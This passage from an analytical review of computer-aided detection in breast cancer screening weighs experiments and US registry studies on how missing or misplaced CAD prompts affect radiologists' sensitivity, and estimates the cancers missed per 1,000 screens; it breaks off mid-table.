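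In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) had 24 people search 5,000 images, of which 100 (2%) contained a cancer. A red box served as the prompt. Among the 100 images with cancer, the box surrounded the cancer in 60, was in the wrong place in 20, and was missing from 20. Participants missed about 25% of the cancers in images with no box, significantly more than a separate group missed without CAD. However, the group without CAD searched only 1,000 images at 2% prevalence, so tedium may explain some of the difference.

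In this experiment, making cancer rarer increased misses most when there was no prompt. If radiologists respond the same way, test sets in which half the women have cancer could understate the loss in detection in a clinic. But when Kunar and colleagues had participants look for eight different masses, four cancerous and four benign, the participants missed about as many at low prevalence as at high.

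The participants in this harder task also had to say whether each mass they found was cancerous. They were worse at identifying both cancers and benign masses that lay outside a misplaced box. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed that anything outside the box was benign, which would be reinterpretation, but that assumption should have made them better at identifying the benign masses. Perhaps the misplaced box just distracted them.

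Kunar's 2022 experiments tested whether the timing of the prompts matters. Of the images, 10% contained a cancer. Twenty people read 1,000 images with the prompts visible from the start. For another 1,000, they answered, saw the prompts, and answered again.

| Cancers missed | Prompts shown at once | Prompts shown after a first search |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 29% | 21% |
| Correctly prompted | 6% | 11% |
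| Prompt in the wrong place | higher | significantly lower |
| No prompt | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Searching first helped only when the prompt was in the wrong place. Kunar thinks participants may have assumed that the misplaced prompt marked something they had overlooked, and so changed their answer to "cancer". That answer would have counted as correct because the experiment did not record which spot they had in mind. But the same assumption should also have produced more false alarms on healthy images with a prompt, and there was no significant increase. A simpler explanation seems to be that people often found the cancer before the misplaced prompt could distract them.

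Delaying the prompts did not significantly help on images that had no prompt, and Alberdi and colleagues found their largest loss on images of this kind. Kunar argues that her results count against the safety-net idea, because people did better overall when they searched before seeing the prompts. But she compared two ways of using CAD and had no readings without it, so her results would not show whether people searched less carefully in both conditions because they were relying on CAD.

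The participants also worked very quickly. When they searched first, they averaged about 1.3 seconds for their first answer and half a second for the next. Radiologists in one of the Dutch studies described below took about 70 seconds per case.

If people rely too much on CAD, a warning might help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) found that a mild warning made no difference to untrained participants. A strong warning with an instruction to ignore CAD reduced misses when the prompt was in the wrong place, but only when half the images contained a mass. When 10% did, it reduced false alarms but not misses. The comparison group had been told about CAD's benefits and instructed to use it, so even the reduction in misses may overstate what a warning would add in a clinic.

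### When relying on a missing prompt makes sense

Reinterpretation is not necessarily a mistake. Alberdi and colleagues point out that CAD places so many false prompts that the absence of a prompt may often be more informative than its presence. They also cite research on warning systems suggesting that it can be efficient not to act when no alarm sounds, even though this will sometimes be wrong.

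In the British trial's sets, for example, 1.5 of 20 cancers (7.5%) and 8.5 of 40 normal cases (21%) had a blank printout, taking the midpoints of the published ranges. A woman with cancer was therefore about a third as likely to have a blank printout as a woman without it.

Suppose a reader sees a lesion and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is cancer, which is odds of 10 to 90. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the reader sees a blank printout:

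new odds = old odds × P(blank | cancer) / P(blank | no cancer)

new odds = (10 / 90) × (7.5% / 21%) ≈ 0.04

The chance of cancer falls from 10% to about 4%. If the printout had at least one prompt somewhere, the same method would raise it only to between 11% and 12%. So for the case as a whole, a blank printout is much more informative than a printout with prompts. (Alberdi and colleagues' text gives a higher share of normal cases without prompts, 23% to 41%, which would lower the chance of cancer to about 2.5%.)

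Whether 4% is low enough to skip a recall depends on how many healthy women it is worth recalling to find one cancer. If 100 of 1,000 women with lesions like this one had cancer, about 199 of the 1,000 would have blank printouts, including seven or eight with cancer. A reader who recalled none of the 199 would spare about 191 healthy women further tests but miss those cancers.

Morton and colleagues thought it acceptable to recall 199 more women at the Mayo Clinic to find eight cancers. By that standard, the reader should also recall the women with blank printouts. A 4% chance of cancer is low, but it is still several times the average for screened women.

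The 4% is also flawed because the calculation treats the reader's impression and the blank printout as independent evidence, when both depend on the same image. The reader may have put the lesion at only 10% because it was faint, and CAD may have failed to mark it for the same reason. If so, lowering the estimate again because of the blank printout counts the faintness twice.

Cancers that are hard for CAD to detect tend to be hard for people too. The reader therefore needs to know how often CAD leaves the printout blank for cancers as faint as this one. That rate is probably higher than the 7.5% for all cancers.

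| Share of equally faint cancers with a blank printout (invented, except 7.5%) | Chance of cancer after a blank printout |
|---|---|
| 7.5%, as for all cancers | 4% |
| 15% | 7% |
| 21%, as for normal cases | 10% (no change) |

The 21% figure for normal cases would also need correcting, because CAD is presumably more likely to mark a healthy woman's mammogram if it contains a shadow that worries the reader. Fewer than 21% of such women would then have a blank printout, which makes a blank printout even less reassuring. A reader who relies on CAD's overall record will therefore trust a missing prompt too much when the lesion is faint, which is when CAD is most likely to miss a cancer.

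### Marks that stay hidden until the reader asks

Dutch researchers tried a different display, which shows no prompts at first. The reader can click on any spot that looks suspicious, and if CAD has marked it, an outline appears with a score for how suspicious it is. This design should prevent much of the reduced search, because no prompts draw the reader's attention elsewhere and no blank printout encourages the reader to stop looking early. It could make reinterpretation more common, though, because a reader who clicks on a cancer and sees no outline may take that as evidence that this particular lesion is not cancer.

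Samulski and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, tested the display with four screening radiologists and five other people with experience reading mammograms. All nine read 120 cases with and without CAD. Forty of the cases contained a malignant mass that the original readers had missed, which is why the sensitivities are so low. Each sensitivity is an average over false recall rates from 0% to 10%.

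| Average sensitivity | Without CAD | With marks on request | Reader and CAD scores combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall gain with marks on request was statistically significant, and reading took about as long as without CAD. The four radiologists gained much less than the other readers, and one of them did worse.

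The last column is relevant to whether it is rational to rely on a missing mark. The formula averaged the reader's score for each finding with CAD's score, which counted as zero if CAD had not marked the spot. This lowered the score of every unmarked finding, including real cancers, but average sensitivity still rose. Some of that gain presumably came from lesions that CAD scored highly. Even so, a method that discounts unmarked findings can find more cancers overall while making the unmarked ones harder to find.

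Samulski and colleagues also recorded where readers clicked. On average, readers checked or reported all but five of the 41 places where CAD had correctly marked a cancer. They had evidently looked at most of these cancers, so misjudgement was a bigger problem than oversight. But they knew roughly how many cases contained cancer and had to mark at least one finding unless a case was obviously normal, so they may have searched more thoroughly than in ordinary screening.

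In a later study, *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, Hupse and colleagues (2013) compared CAD marks shown on request with ordinary prompts. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases, 80 of them cancers, once with each display. The researchers measured how well readers located cancers at false recall rates of up to 20%. The average score rose significantly, from 0.57 without CAD to 0.62 with marks on request, while ordinary prompts had no effect.

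The readings without CAD came from the sessions with ordinary prompts, before readers turned the prompts on. If readers searched less because they knew prompts would follow, the score of 0.57 underestimates how well they read without CAD, and some of the gain from marks on request only made up for the reduced searching.

The two displays may also have marked different numbers of cancers. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* gives the readers' sensitivity as 84% (67 of 80 cancers) with prompts and 91% (73 of 80) with marks on request. An average over 12 readers would rarely be a whole number of cancers in both cases, so these are more likely the numbers of cancers that CAD marked. If so, CAD left 13 cancers unmarked with prompts and seven with marks on request, and the advantage of marks on request may partly reflect a lower threshold.

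Readers also have to choose to use such a display. In Kunar's study, untrained participants who could request prompts did so on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when prompts appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was 17% rather than 30%.

The Dutch results show that a different display can make CAD more useful for judging masses. We cannot tell from them whether it reduces omission loss, because the published results do not separate out the cancers that CAD left unmarked. Samulski and colleagues' set had only seven such cancers, so even a loss of 10 percentage points would have meant less than one more missed cancer per reader on average.

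## What the US registry studies found

Most of the evidence so far comes from test sets of selected mammograms, or from clinics where every reader used CAD. Because American clinics adopted CAD at different times, researchers could also compare ordinary screening with and without it. Three large analyses of this kind, published in 2007, 2011 and 2015, used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium. None showed a clear improvement in cancer detection. In one part of the 2015 analysis, radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD detected a significantly smaller share of cancers when they used it.

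### How the registries count missed cancers

The consortium is a federally funded network of mammography registries. Each registry collects the results of screening mammograms in its area, and researchers link these to cancer registry records of new diagnoses in the same population. The New Hampshire registry, for example, covers more than 85% of the state's screening mammograms.

American radiologists give every mammogram a code from 0 to 5. The researchers counted a mammogram as positive if its code was 0, 4 or 5, which mean that the woman needs more tests or that the radiologist suspects cancer. A code of 3, "probably benign", counted as positive only if the radiologist also wanted an immediate follow-up. The researchers then looked for cancers that doctors diagnosed over the next year:

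sensitivity = cancers diagnosed within a year of a positive mammogram / all cancers diagnosed within a year of a mammogram

If a radiologist reads a mammogram as normal and the woman finds a lump eight months later, the registries count her cancer as a miss. If she notices nothing and her next screen finds the cancer 13 months later, they count the first mammogram as correctly negative, even if the cancer was visible on it. The registries therefore include some, but not all, of the overlooked cancers that the Mayo Clinic study could not count.

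A bigger gap in the data is that none of the three analyses used a record of what CAD had marked. In the first two, the researchers knew only whether a facility was using CAD at the time, and in the third they knew only whether the radiologist had used it for that examination. They therefore could not separate prompted from unprompted cancers or measure omission loss directly. They measured CAD's average effect on all cancers, in which the benefit from helpful prompts could offset the harm from missing ones.

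### Seven facilities before and after CAD

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first analysis, which covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002 (Ridley, 2007, *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*). Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during those years. All seven used ImageChecker, for an average of 18 months.

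| The seven facilities that adopted CAD | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Women with cancer diagnosed within a year | 438 | 156 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The changes in specificity, recalls and biopsies were statistically significant, but the changes in sensitivity and cancer detection were not. Among 156 women with cancer, a 3.6-point gain in sensitivity means five or six more had their cancer detected. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity with CAD ran from 77.3% to 89.4%, so the data are compatible with either a useful gain or a small loss. Fenton's team calculated that measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity well would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read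 with CAD.

Radiologists at these facilities clearly acted on some of the false prompts. Their recall rate rose by about three in every hundred women, which suggests that using CAD does not make readers generally reluctant to recall. They could still have become worse at detecting only the cancers that CAD failed to mark.

Defenders of CAD had several complaints. AuntMinnie pointed out that radiologists had read only 7% of the mammograms with CAD, an average of just 821 each. Those would have included the mammograms of about four women with cancer, which gave each radiologist little chance to learn when to trust a prompt. Fenton told Ridley that 18 months was not a short time, and that a learning curve that long would itself be important. His team had also left out the first three months at each facility, with little change in the results, and had found no sign that the effects of CAD faded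 with time.

Andy Smith of Hologic, which by then owned R2, objected that the women in the two groups differed. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, added that the radiologists who used CAD were less experienced. They were right about the comparison between facilities. Women at the 36 facilities that never adopted CAD were older and had denser breasts, and their radiologists had more years of practice. But specificity also dropped within the seven facilities that adopted CAD, where the women and the radiologists changed very little between the periods before and after adoption.

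Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of the analysis who also advised R2 and owned equity in it, blamed the fall in accuracy on the large number of false prompts. He advised radiologists to use CAD as designed and never to withdraw a recall because CAD had not marked the spot. He evidently thought some radiologists might do this, but his team had no data on whether they did.

### A larger set of film mammograms

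Fenton and colleagues repeated the work on a larger scale in 2011. According to the abstract of *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* on Cancer.fr, they analysed more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women in seven states between 1998 and 2006. Of the 90 facilities, 25 had adopted CAD. According to NEJM Clinician, 7,722 of the women had cancer, and 1,013 of those had their mammograms read with CAD, more than six times as many as in the first analysis. The two analyses cover overlapping years and use data from the same consortium, so they probably share many mammograms and are not independent.

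At the facilities that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, a much smaller drop than in the 2007 study but still statistically significant. After adjustment for differences such as age and breast density, the odds that a radiologist recalled a woman with cancer were 6% higher with CAD. The 95% confidence interval ran from 16% lower to 33% higher, so there was again no clear effect on sensitivity.

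Health Imaging's *JNCI: Mammo CAD falls short* also reports a statistically significant fall in the cancer detection rate after these facilities adopted CAD. It does not give the rates, but multiplying the recall rate by the share of recalled women who had cancer gives an estimate. Before CAD, the facilities recalled 8.4% of women, and 4.3% of those had cancer, or about 3.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. With CAD, they recalled 8.9%, and 3.6% of those had cancer, or about 3.2 per 1,000. At facilities without CAD, the recall rate fell slightly over the same years and the share of recalled women with cancer stayed steady, so the detection rate probably fell by only about 2%.

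This looks like evidence that readers missed cancers with CAD, but sensitivity did not fall. If readers had missed many more cancers, some should have been diagnosed within the year and lowered sensitivity. Either most of the extra missed cancers went undetected until a later screen, or fewer women at these facilities had cancer in the later years. In the adjusted analysis, the team reported only that CAD was not associated with a higher detection rate.

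Bonnie Rush, a breast imaging consultant, objected in AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* that the data came from film mammograms, that newer software produced fewer false prompts, and that Fenton had not said which CAD systems the facilities used. Fenton's team had acknowledged that it lacked information on the software. It had also assumed that radiologists at these facilities used CAD for every mammogram. Any mammograms they read without it would have made the comparison less accurate.

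### Digital mammograms

The third analysis addressed the objection about film by using digital mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009.

| Digital mammograms, 2003 to 2009 | With CAD | Without CAD |
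|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Women with cancer diagnosed within a year | 2,520 | 639 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 85.3% (83.6 to 86.9) | 87.3% (84.5 to 89.7) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 91.6% (91.0 to 92.2) | 91.4% (90.6 to 92.0) |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The two-point difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant, and part of it probably reflects how often the women were screened. Of the mammograms read with CAD, 73% came about a year after the previous one, compared with 58% of those read without it. Measured sensitivity tends to be lower in recently screened women because the earlier mammogram has already found many of the easier cancers. Among women with a one-year gap between mammograms, sensitivity was 83.2% with CAD and 84.0% without it. Across all the women, after adjustment for the time between mammograms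 and other differences, the odds of recalling a woman with cancer were still 19% lower with CAD, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 10% higher.

Radiologists' inexperience with CAD does not seem to explain the lack of benefit. When Lehman and colleagues excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD, they found no differences in any performance measure.

### Radiologists who read both ways

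Among the 107 of 271 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. In the analysis that compared each radiologist's readings with CAD only to the same radiologist's readings without it, the odds of recalling a woman with cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.97).

This result suggests that CAD did harm, as does a wider comparison in the same paper. Among the 135 radiologists who had read a mammogram from at least one woman with cancer, sensitivity was 84.9% with CAD and 89.3% without it, and overall accuracy was significantly lower with CAD. The result for the 107 radiologists also avoids the main weakness of Alberdi and colleagues' experiments, in which different people read with and without CAD. The adjusted odds of clearing a healthy woman were practically the same with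 and without CAD (odds ratio 1.02), so the 107 did not become more reluctant to recall women in general.

The authors cite evidence, including Taplin's experiment, that CAD leaves some cancers unmarked and that readers overlook cancers more often when CAD does not mark them. They also caution that the result comes from a subgroup. Their manuscript had concluded that CAD may lead to missed cancers, but the published abstract omits this conclusion.

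Missing prompts alone could hardly have caused a drop this large. If CAD left a fifth of the cancers unprompted, readers' sensitivity for those cancers would have to fall by more than 30 points to lower overall sensitivity by 6.3 points, even if the prompts on the other cancers didn't help. It fell by about 7 points in Taplin's experiment and by about 18, before any correction, in Alberdi and colleagues'. Something else must have contributed, perhaps chance or a difference between the women screened with and without CAD.

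The 107 radiologists read 337,572 mammograms with CAD and only 45,990 without it. If cancer was as common in the smaller group as in the study as a whole, about 230 of those women had it. The radiologists' sensitivity without CAD was 89.6%, which means they missed about 24 of these cancers. At 83.3%, their sensitivity with CAD, they would have missed about 39, so the difference between the two rates depends on about 15 women.

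These cancers were also spread unevenly among the readers. The median radiologist in the group used CAD for 93% of mammograms. At that rate, a radiologist who read the group's average number of mammograms would have read about 250 without CAD, and perhaps one of those women would have had cancer. Such a radiologist adds almost nothing to a comparison of each radiologist's readings with and without CAD, so most of the information must come from the minority who often worked without it.

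Nobody knows why a radiologist used CAD for one mammogram and not for another. Many worked both at sites that had CAD and at sites that did not, and the sites may have differed in their equipment or patients. Lehman and colleagues also suggest that radiologists may have preferred to use CAD on difficult mammograms, which would make its sensitivity look worse than it was. In this comparison they adjusted for age, ethnicity and time since the last mammogram, but not for breast density or examination year.

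### More early cancers and fewer invasive ones

All three analyses point to a difference between ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, and invasive cancer, which has spread into the surrounding tissue. DCIS often appears on a mammogram as calcifications, while invasive cancers more often appear as masses, which CAD marks less reliably.

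| Analysis | Measure | DCIS | Invasive cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Detected per 1,000, before and after CAD | 1.17 to 1.57 | 2.98 to 2.63 |
| 2011 | Odds ratio for sensitivity with CAD | 1.55 (0.83 to 2.91) | 0.96 (0.75 to 1.24) |
| 2015 | Detected per 1,000, without and with CAD | 0.9 and 1.2 | 3.0 and 2.9 |

The difference in DCIS detection in 2015 was statistically significant, but none of the changes in invasive cancer detection was. This pattern would appear if prompts helped readers find calcifications and missing prompts led them to pass over masses, for which Taplin measured a loss. That is only a hint, because the figures for invasive cancer are also compatible with no change.

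Supporters of CAD see the shift as a success. Stephen Feig, a professor of radiology at the University of California, Irvine, told Ridley that most DCIS found by mammography will progress to invasive disease. If so, finding more of it early would mean fewer invasive cancers later. Fenton answered that many of these growths may develop so slowly that they would never cause the woman problems, or that ordinary screening would still catch them at an early invasive stage. The fall in invasive cancers in his 2007 data also came very soon for such a benefit, since the facilities had used CAD for only 18 months on average.

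After the first analysis by Fenton's team, Tommy Cupples, a radiologist who researched CAD, argued that no conclusion about its benefit was possible without the size and stage of the tumours. The second analysis, in 2011, included both, so the team could check whether CAD led to earlier diagnosis. Invasive cancers were no smaller and no less advanced with CAD than without it. Health Imaging adds that at the CAD facilities, the detection rate for DCIS stayed stable while the rate for invasive cancer fell. That would raise the share of cancers that were DCIS without radiologists finding any more of it.

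### Cancers that stay hidden for more than a year

Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argued that the one-year follow-up hides much of CAD's benefit, and that this substantially affected both of Fenton's analyses.

In his example, a clinic detects 800 cancers a year and misses 200 that come to light before the next screen, so its measured sensitivity is 800 / 1,000, or 80%. After adopting CAD, it finds another 100 cancers that it would otherwise have found a year later, and its measured sensitivity becomes 900 / 1,100, or 81.8%. The clinic detects 12.5% more cancers, but its measured sensitivity rises by only 1.8 points because the earlier figure left out similar cancers that were present but not yet found. If it had included 100 such cancers, the earlier sensitivity would have been 800 / 1,100, or 72.7%, and the true gain about nine points.

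Levman is right about this, but the same arithmetic can also hide harm. Suppose instead that CAD leads the clinic to miss 100 of the 800 cancers it would otherwise have detected, and that these cause no symptoms before the next screen. Measured sensitivity then falls by 2.2 points to 77.8% (700 / 900), while true sensitivity falls by ten points to 70% (700 / 1,000). With one year of follow-up, measured sensitivity understates the effect of CAD, whether CAD helps or harms detection.

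Levman also suggests that the problem may explain why sensitivity in the 2011 analysis was lower with CAD than at facilities that never used it. But in his example the problem only makes a real gain look smaller, so the lower sensitivity must also have another cause, such as a difference between the facilities before any of them bought CAD.

He recommends comparing detection rates instead, which need no follow-up, and only in the first round of screening with CAD. Women who return for later rounds have fewer cancers left to find, because CAD has already led to some being diagnosed earlier. Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist then at the University of Chicago, took a similar view. According to AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011), he called most CAD studies invalid and said that users could at best hope to find cancers at an earlier stage, not to find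 more of them.

The seven facilities in Fenton's first analysis come closest to Levman's test because they had only recently adopted CAD. Their detection rate rose from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. The gain in Levman's example would have raised it to about 4.7. The confidence interval, 3.51 to 4.98, includes both that rate and a drop of more than a tenth. The detection rate is a fairer measure than sensitivity here, but there were too few cancers to settle the argument.

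### A practice that reported a benefit

Gromet's results from Charlotte Radiology, published in 2008, were the main rebuttal to Fenton. In 2003 the practice switched from two readings of each mammogram to a single reading with CAD. The same nine radiologists did the first readings before the switch and the single readings after it. They read 118,808 mammograms with CAD, almost four times as many as in Fenton's first analysis. The main results in this table come from AuntMinnie, and the last row is calculated from them.

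| Charlotte Radiology | First reader alone | Both readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.2% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Sensitivity | 81.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.12 | 4.46 | 4.20 |
| Known missed cancers per 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Gromet (2008), in *Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection to Double Reading of Screening Mammograms*, concluded that CAD improves a single reader's performance. Sensitivity was nine percentage points higher with CAD than for the first reader alone, but the detection rate rose by only 2%, so most of the apparent gain came from a drop in the number of known missed cancers.

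At least part of that drop comes from how missed cancers were counted. When the practice read every mammogram twice, the second reader found 0.34 cancers per 1,000 that the first had overlooked, and each counted as a miss for the first reader. After the practice stopped double reading, cancers that the reader overlooked counted as misses only if they came to light within the follow-up period. If none of the cancers found only by the second reader would have come to light in that time, the first reader's sensitivity, calculated the same way as for the CAD readings, would be 4.12 / (4.12 + 0.61), or about 87%. The advantage of CAD would then be about three points instead of nine.

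The second reader made Gromet's earlier figures more complete, since fewer cancers would go uncounted, but not the later ones. This favours CAD, although Levman thought that having a second reader made the comparison more reliable. The first readers also knew that a colleague would check their work, so they may have searched less carefully than a radiologist who reads alone. Compared with both readers together, the single reader with CAD recalled fewer women but found 6% fewer cancers per 1,000. Gromet reports that the two methods differed only slightly in sensitivity and that the difference was not statistically significant.

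### A practice where nothing changed

David Gur and colleagues had already published a simpler comparison in 2004. They counted recalls and cancers for 24 radiologists at one academic practice, who read 56,432 mammograms without CAD and 59,139 with it. The recall rate was 11.39% without CAD and 11.40% with it. The radiologists detected 3.49 cancers per 1,000 without CAD and 3.55 with it, a rise of 1.7% (95% interval −11% to 19%).

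The seven busiest radiologists, who had each read more than 8,000 screening mammograms over three years, detected slightly fewer cancers with CAD than without it (3.49 against 3.61 per 1,000) and recalled slightly fewer women. Neither change was statistically significant, but the results show no sign that heavy users learned to benefit more from the prompts.

Gur's team compared detection rates rather than sensitivity, so the one-year follow-up problem does not affect their results, but there could still be gains and losses that offset each other. The almost identical recall rates suggest that radiologists in this practice changed their behaviour less than those at Fenton's seven facilities, where recalls rose by nearly a third.

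### The dispute over payment

The first registry analysis soon led to a dispute over cost. Fenton's team estimated that using CAD nationwide could add about $550 million a year, or 18%, to the cost of screening mammography, including the extra tests. Private insurers threatened to cut payments, according to AuntMinnie, and one of the largest, UnitedHealthcare, considered doing so in October 2007 but postponed its decision the next month.

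Researchers disagreed about what evidence would justify paying for CAD. Ferris Hall, a radiologist in Boston who wrote an editorial on the 2007 analysis, called for larger controlled studies that measured deaths from breast cancer. Donald Berry, a biostatistician at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, argued in an editorial on the 2011 analysis that even a very large randomised study could hardly detect an effect on deaths, Health Imaging reports. His reason was that few of the additional cancers found with CAD would spread in the short time before readers found them without it. He wanted researchers to improve the software in experiments, not while millions of women were exposed to it.

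By 2015 Medicare was paying roughly $7 for each examination with CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the total at over $400 million a year and questioned paying for a technology with no established benefit to women. In an editorial alongside their paper, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop covering CAD, according to Imaging Technology News' *Editorial responds to study finding computed-aided detection did not improve* (2015).

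In 2017, new billing codes included CAD in the mammogram fee. Radiologists could still use it, but Medicare no longer paid them extra for it.

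## How large the loss would be in a screening population

An omission loss of 7 or 25 percentage points applies only to cancers that CAD fails to mark. The number of cancers a screening programme would miss as a result depends on how common those cancers are and how readers respond to them.

### Why the measured losses differ

| Experiment | What was counted | Readers with and without CAD | Omission loss | Share of finds without CAD that were lost |
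|---|---|---|---|---|
| City University, 2004 | 9 unmarked cancers | Different people | 25 points | 54% |
| City University, 2004 | 11 incorrectly marked cancers | Different people | 13 points | 20% |
| Taplin, 2006 | Unprompted masses | Same 19 people | 7.3 points | 20% |
| British trial, recalls | About 15 unprompted cancers | Same 50 people | 2.3 points | 5% |
| British trial, features marked (2008) | 34 features without a correct prompt | Same 50 people | 4.7 points | not reported |
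| British trial, features rated suspicious (2008) | The same 34 features | Same 50 people | 3.7 points | not reported |

The City University figures are probably the highest because the readers who used CAD seem to have been more cautious already. The rough correction for this lowers the 25 points to 16 and the 13 points to 4. Nearly half the unprompted cancers in that set were also unmarked, and readers lost most on unmarked cancers.

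Patient Care Online gives Taplin's figure only for visible masses, while the recalls in the British trial cover unprompted cancers of every type. The 2008 figures from Alberdi and colleagues count features instead of women, so they cannot be converted directly into numbers of missed cancers. They also leave out the 14 cancers that every reader recalled, where CAD could not have reduced the number of recalls.

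Taplin's 7-point loss is the best single basis for an estimate, because the study compared the same readers and counted missed cancers. A low estimate of 4 points is close to the losses on features and within the margin of error of the trial's recalls. The high estimate of 21 points is the City University loss on unmarked cancers, excluding the doubtful ones. Applying it to every unprompted cancer is deliberately pessimistic, since the loss on incorrectly marked cancers was much smaller.

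### Missed cancers per 1,000 screens

In the 2015 registry analysis, about five women in every 1,000 screened had a cancer diagnosed within a year. If CAD leaves a quarter of those cancers unprompted and the omission loss is 7 points, then:

missed cancers per 1,000 screens = cancers per 1,000 × share unprompted × omission loss

5 × 0.25 × 0.07 ≈ 0.09

Readers would miss one extra cancer in about 11,000 screens. Overall sensitivity would fall by 0.25 × 7, or about 1.8 percentage points, before counting any cancers that the prompts help readers find.

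| Share of cancers unprompted | Loss of 4 points | Loss of 7 points | Loss of 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 per 1,000 (0.4 points) | 0.04 per 1,000 (0.7 points) | 0.11 per 1,000 (2.1 points) |
| 25% | 0.05 per 1,000 (1.0 point) | 0.09 per 1,000 (1.8 points) | 0.26 per 1,000 (5.3 points) |
| 40% | 0.08 per 1,000 (1.6 points) | 0.14 per 1,000 (2.8 points) | 0.42 per 1,000 (8.4 points) |

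The figures in brackets are the fall in overall sensitivity.

At a rate of 0.09 extra missed cancers per 1,000 mammograms, someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would miss one extra cancer about every two years, which is too rarely for any reader to notice from experience.

The FDA estimated that American women had 38.8 million mammograms a year. In the consortium's registries, about 80% of mammograms were for screening, and by 2012 radiologists read 83% of those digitally with CAD. If the whole country was similar, radiologists used CAD on about 26 million screens a year. A 7-point loss would then mean that each year radiologists missed cancers in about 2,300 women that they would have caught without CAD, or in about 900 women if CAD failed to mark only a tenth of cancers. CAD's prompts may have led radiologists to catch as many other cancers, or more.

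British screening finds more cancers per visit, partly because women attend less often. NEJM Clinician gives a rate of 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened for CADET II. If computer-aided detection failed to mark a quarter of those cancers, and readers' detection of the unmarked ones fell by 7 percentage points, the loss would be 0.14 cancers per 1,000 women.

### How many cancers go unprompted

A quarter is a reasonable estimate of the share of cancers that CAD left unmarked at the Mayo Clinic, where Morton and colleagues found that it correctly marked 76%. The share was probably lower in CADET II. James and colleagues reported that CAD prompted all the calcifications, 87% of masses, 80% of asymmetries and 50% of distortions. Weighting these rates by how common each type was gives 12% unprompted. AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers* (2009) gives 20%, perhaps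 because that figure counts cancers with missing prompt records as unmarked.

All these figures describe cancers found at screening. CAD more often fails to mark the cancers that readers miss, as the study that preceded CADET II shows. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) ran a later version of ImageChecker on about 10,000 British mammograms from 1996 and traced the women's cancers for years afterwards. The original readers had not used CAD, so it could not have affected which cancers they found.

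| Cancers included | Number | Unprompted on the 1996 mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Found at the 1996 screen | 85 | 5 (6%) |
| Also interval cancers within one year | 92 | 9 (10%) |
| Also interval cancers in years two and three | 134 | 38 (28%) |
| Also cancers found at the 1999 screen or later | 312 | 193 (62%) |

CAD failed to mark a tenth of the cancers when follow-up lasted one year, as in the American registries, and more than a quarter when it lasted three years, the interval between British screens. A percentage for CAD's sensitivity therefore means little without the length of follow-up.

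The additional cancers are also harder to see, and some were surely invisible in 1996, so the same loss in points may not apply to them. Gilbert and colleagues' readers, using CAD, recalled only 29 of the 193 women with unprompted cancers (15%), compared with 30% of the unprompted masses in Taplin's experiment. If CAD had reduced these recalls by a fifth, as it did for Taplin's radiologists, the readers would have recalled about 36 of the 193 women without it, so CAD would have lowered the recall rate by less than 4 percentage points.

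But those seven women come from only about 10,000 screens, so the loss would be 0.7 per 1,000, about eight times the earlier estimate. Some of the 29 recalls were probably accidental, since the readers also recalled about 5% of healthy women. If ten were accidental, the loss would be nearly 0.5 per 1,000. That is still several times the earlier estimate because it includes cancers that a reader might have caught years early, most of which a one-year count excludes. Which cancers are counted could change the answer as much as the choice between 4 and 21 points.

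Gilbert and colleagues took the 29 recalls as evidence that a missing prompt had not misled their readers. The recalls show that readers did not always defer to CAD, but this does not rule out that missing prompts led them to miss some cancers, because nobody read the same films under the same conditions without CAD.

### Whether the registry studies could have detected the loss

The 2015 analysis found a sensitivity of 87.3% without CAD and an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 with it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.10. An odds ratio is easier to interpret as a sensitivity. Without CAD, the odds of detection were 0.873 / 0.127, or 6.87. Multiplying by each odds ratio and converting back gives:

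| Odds ratio with CAD | Odds of detection | Sensitivity with CAD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
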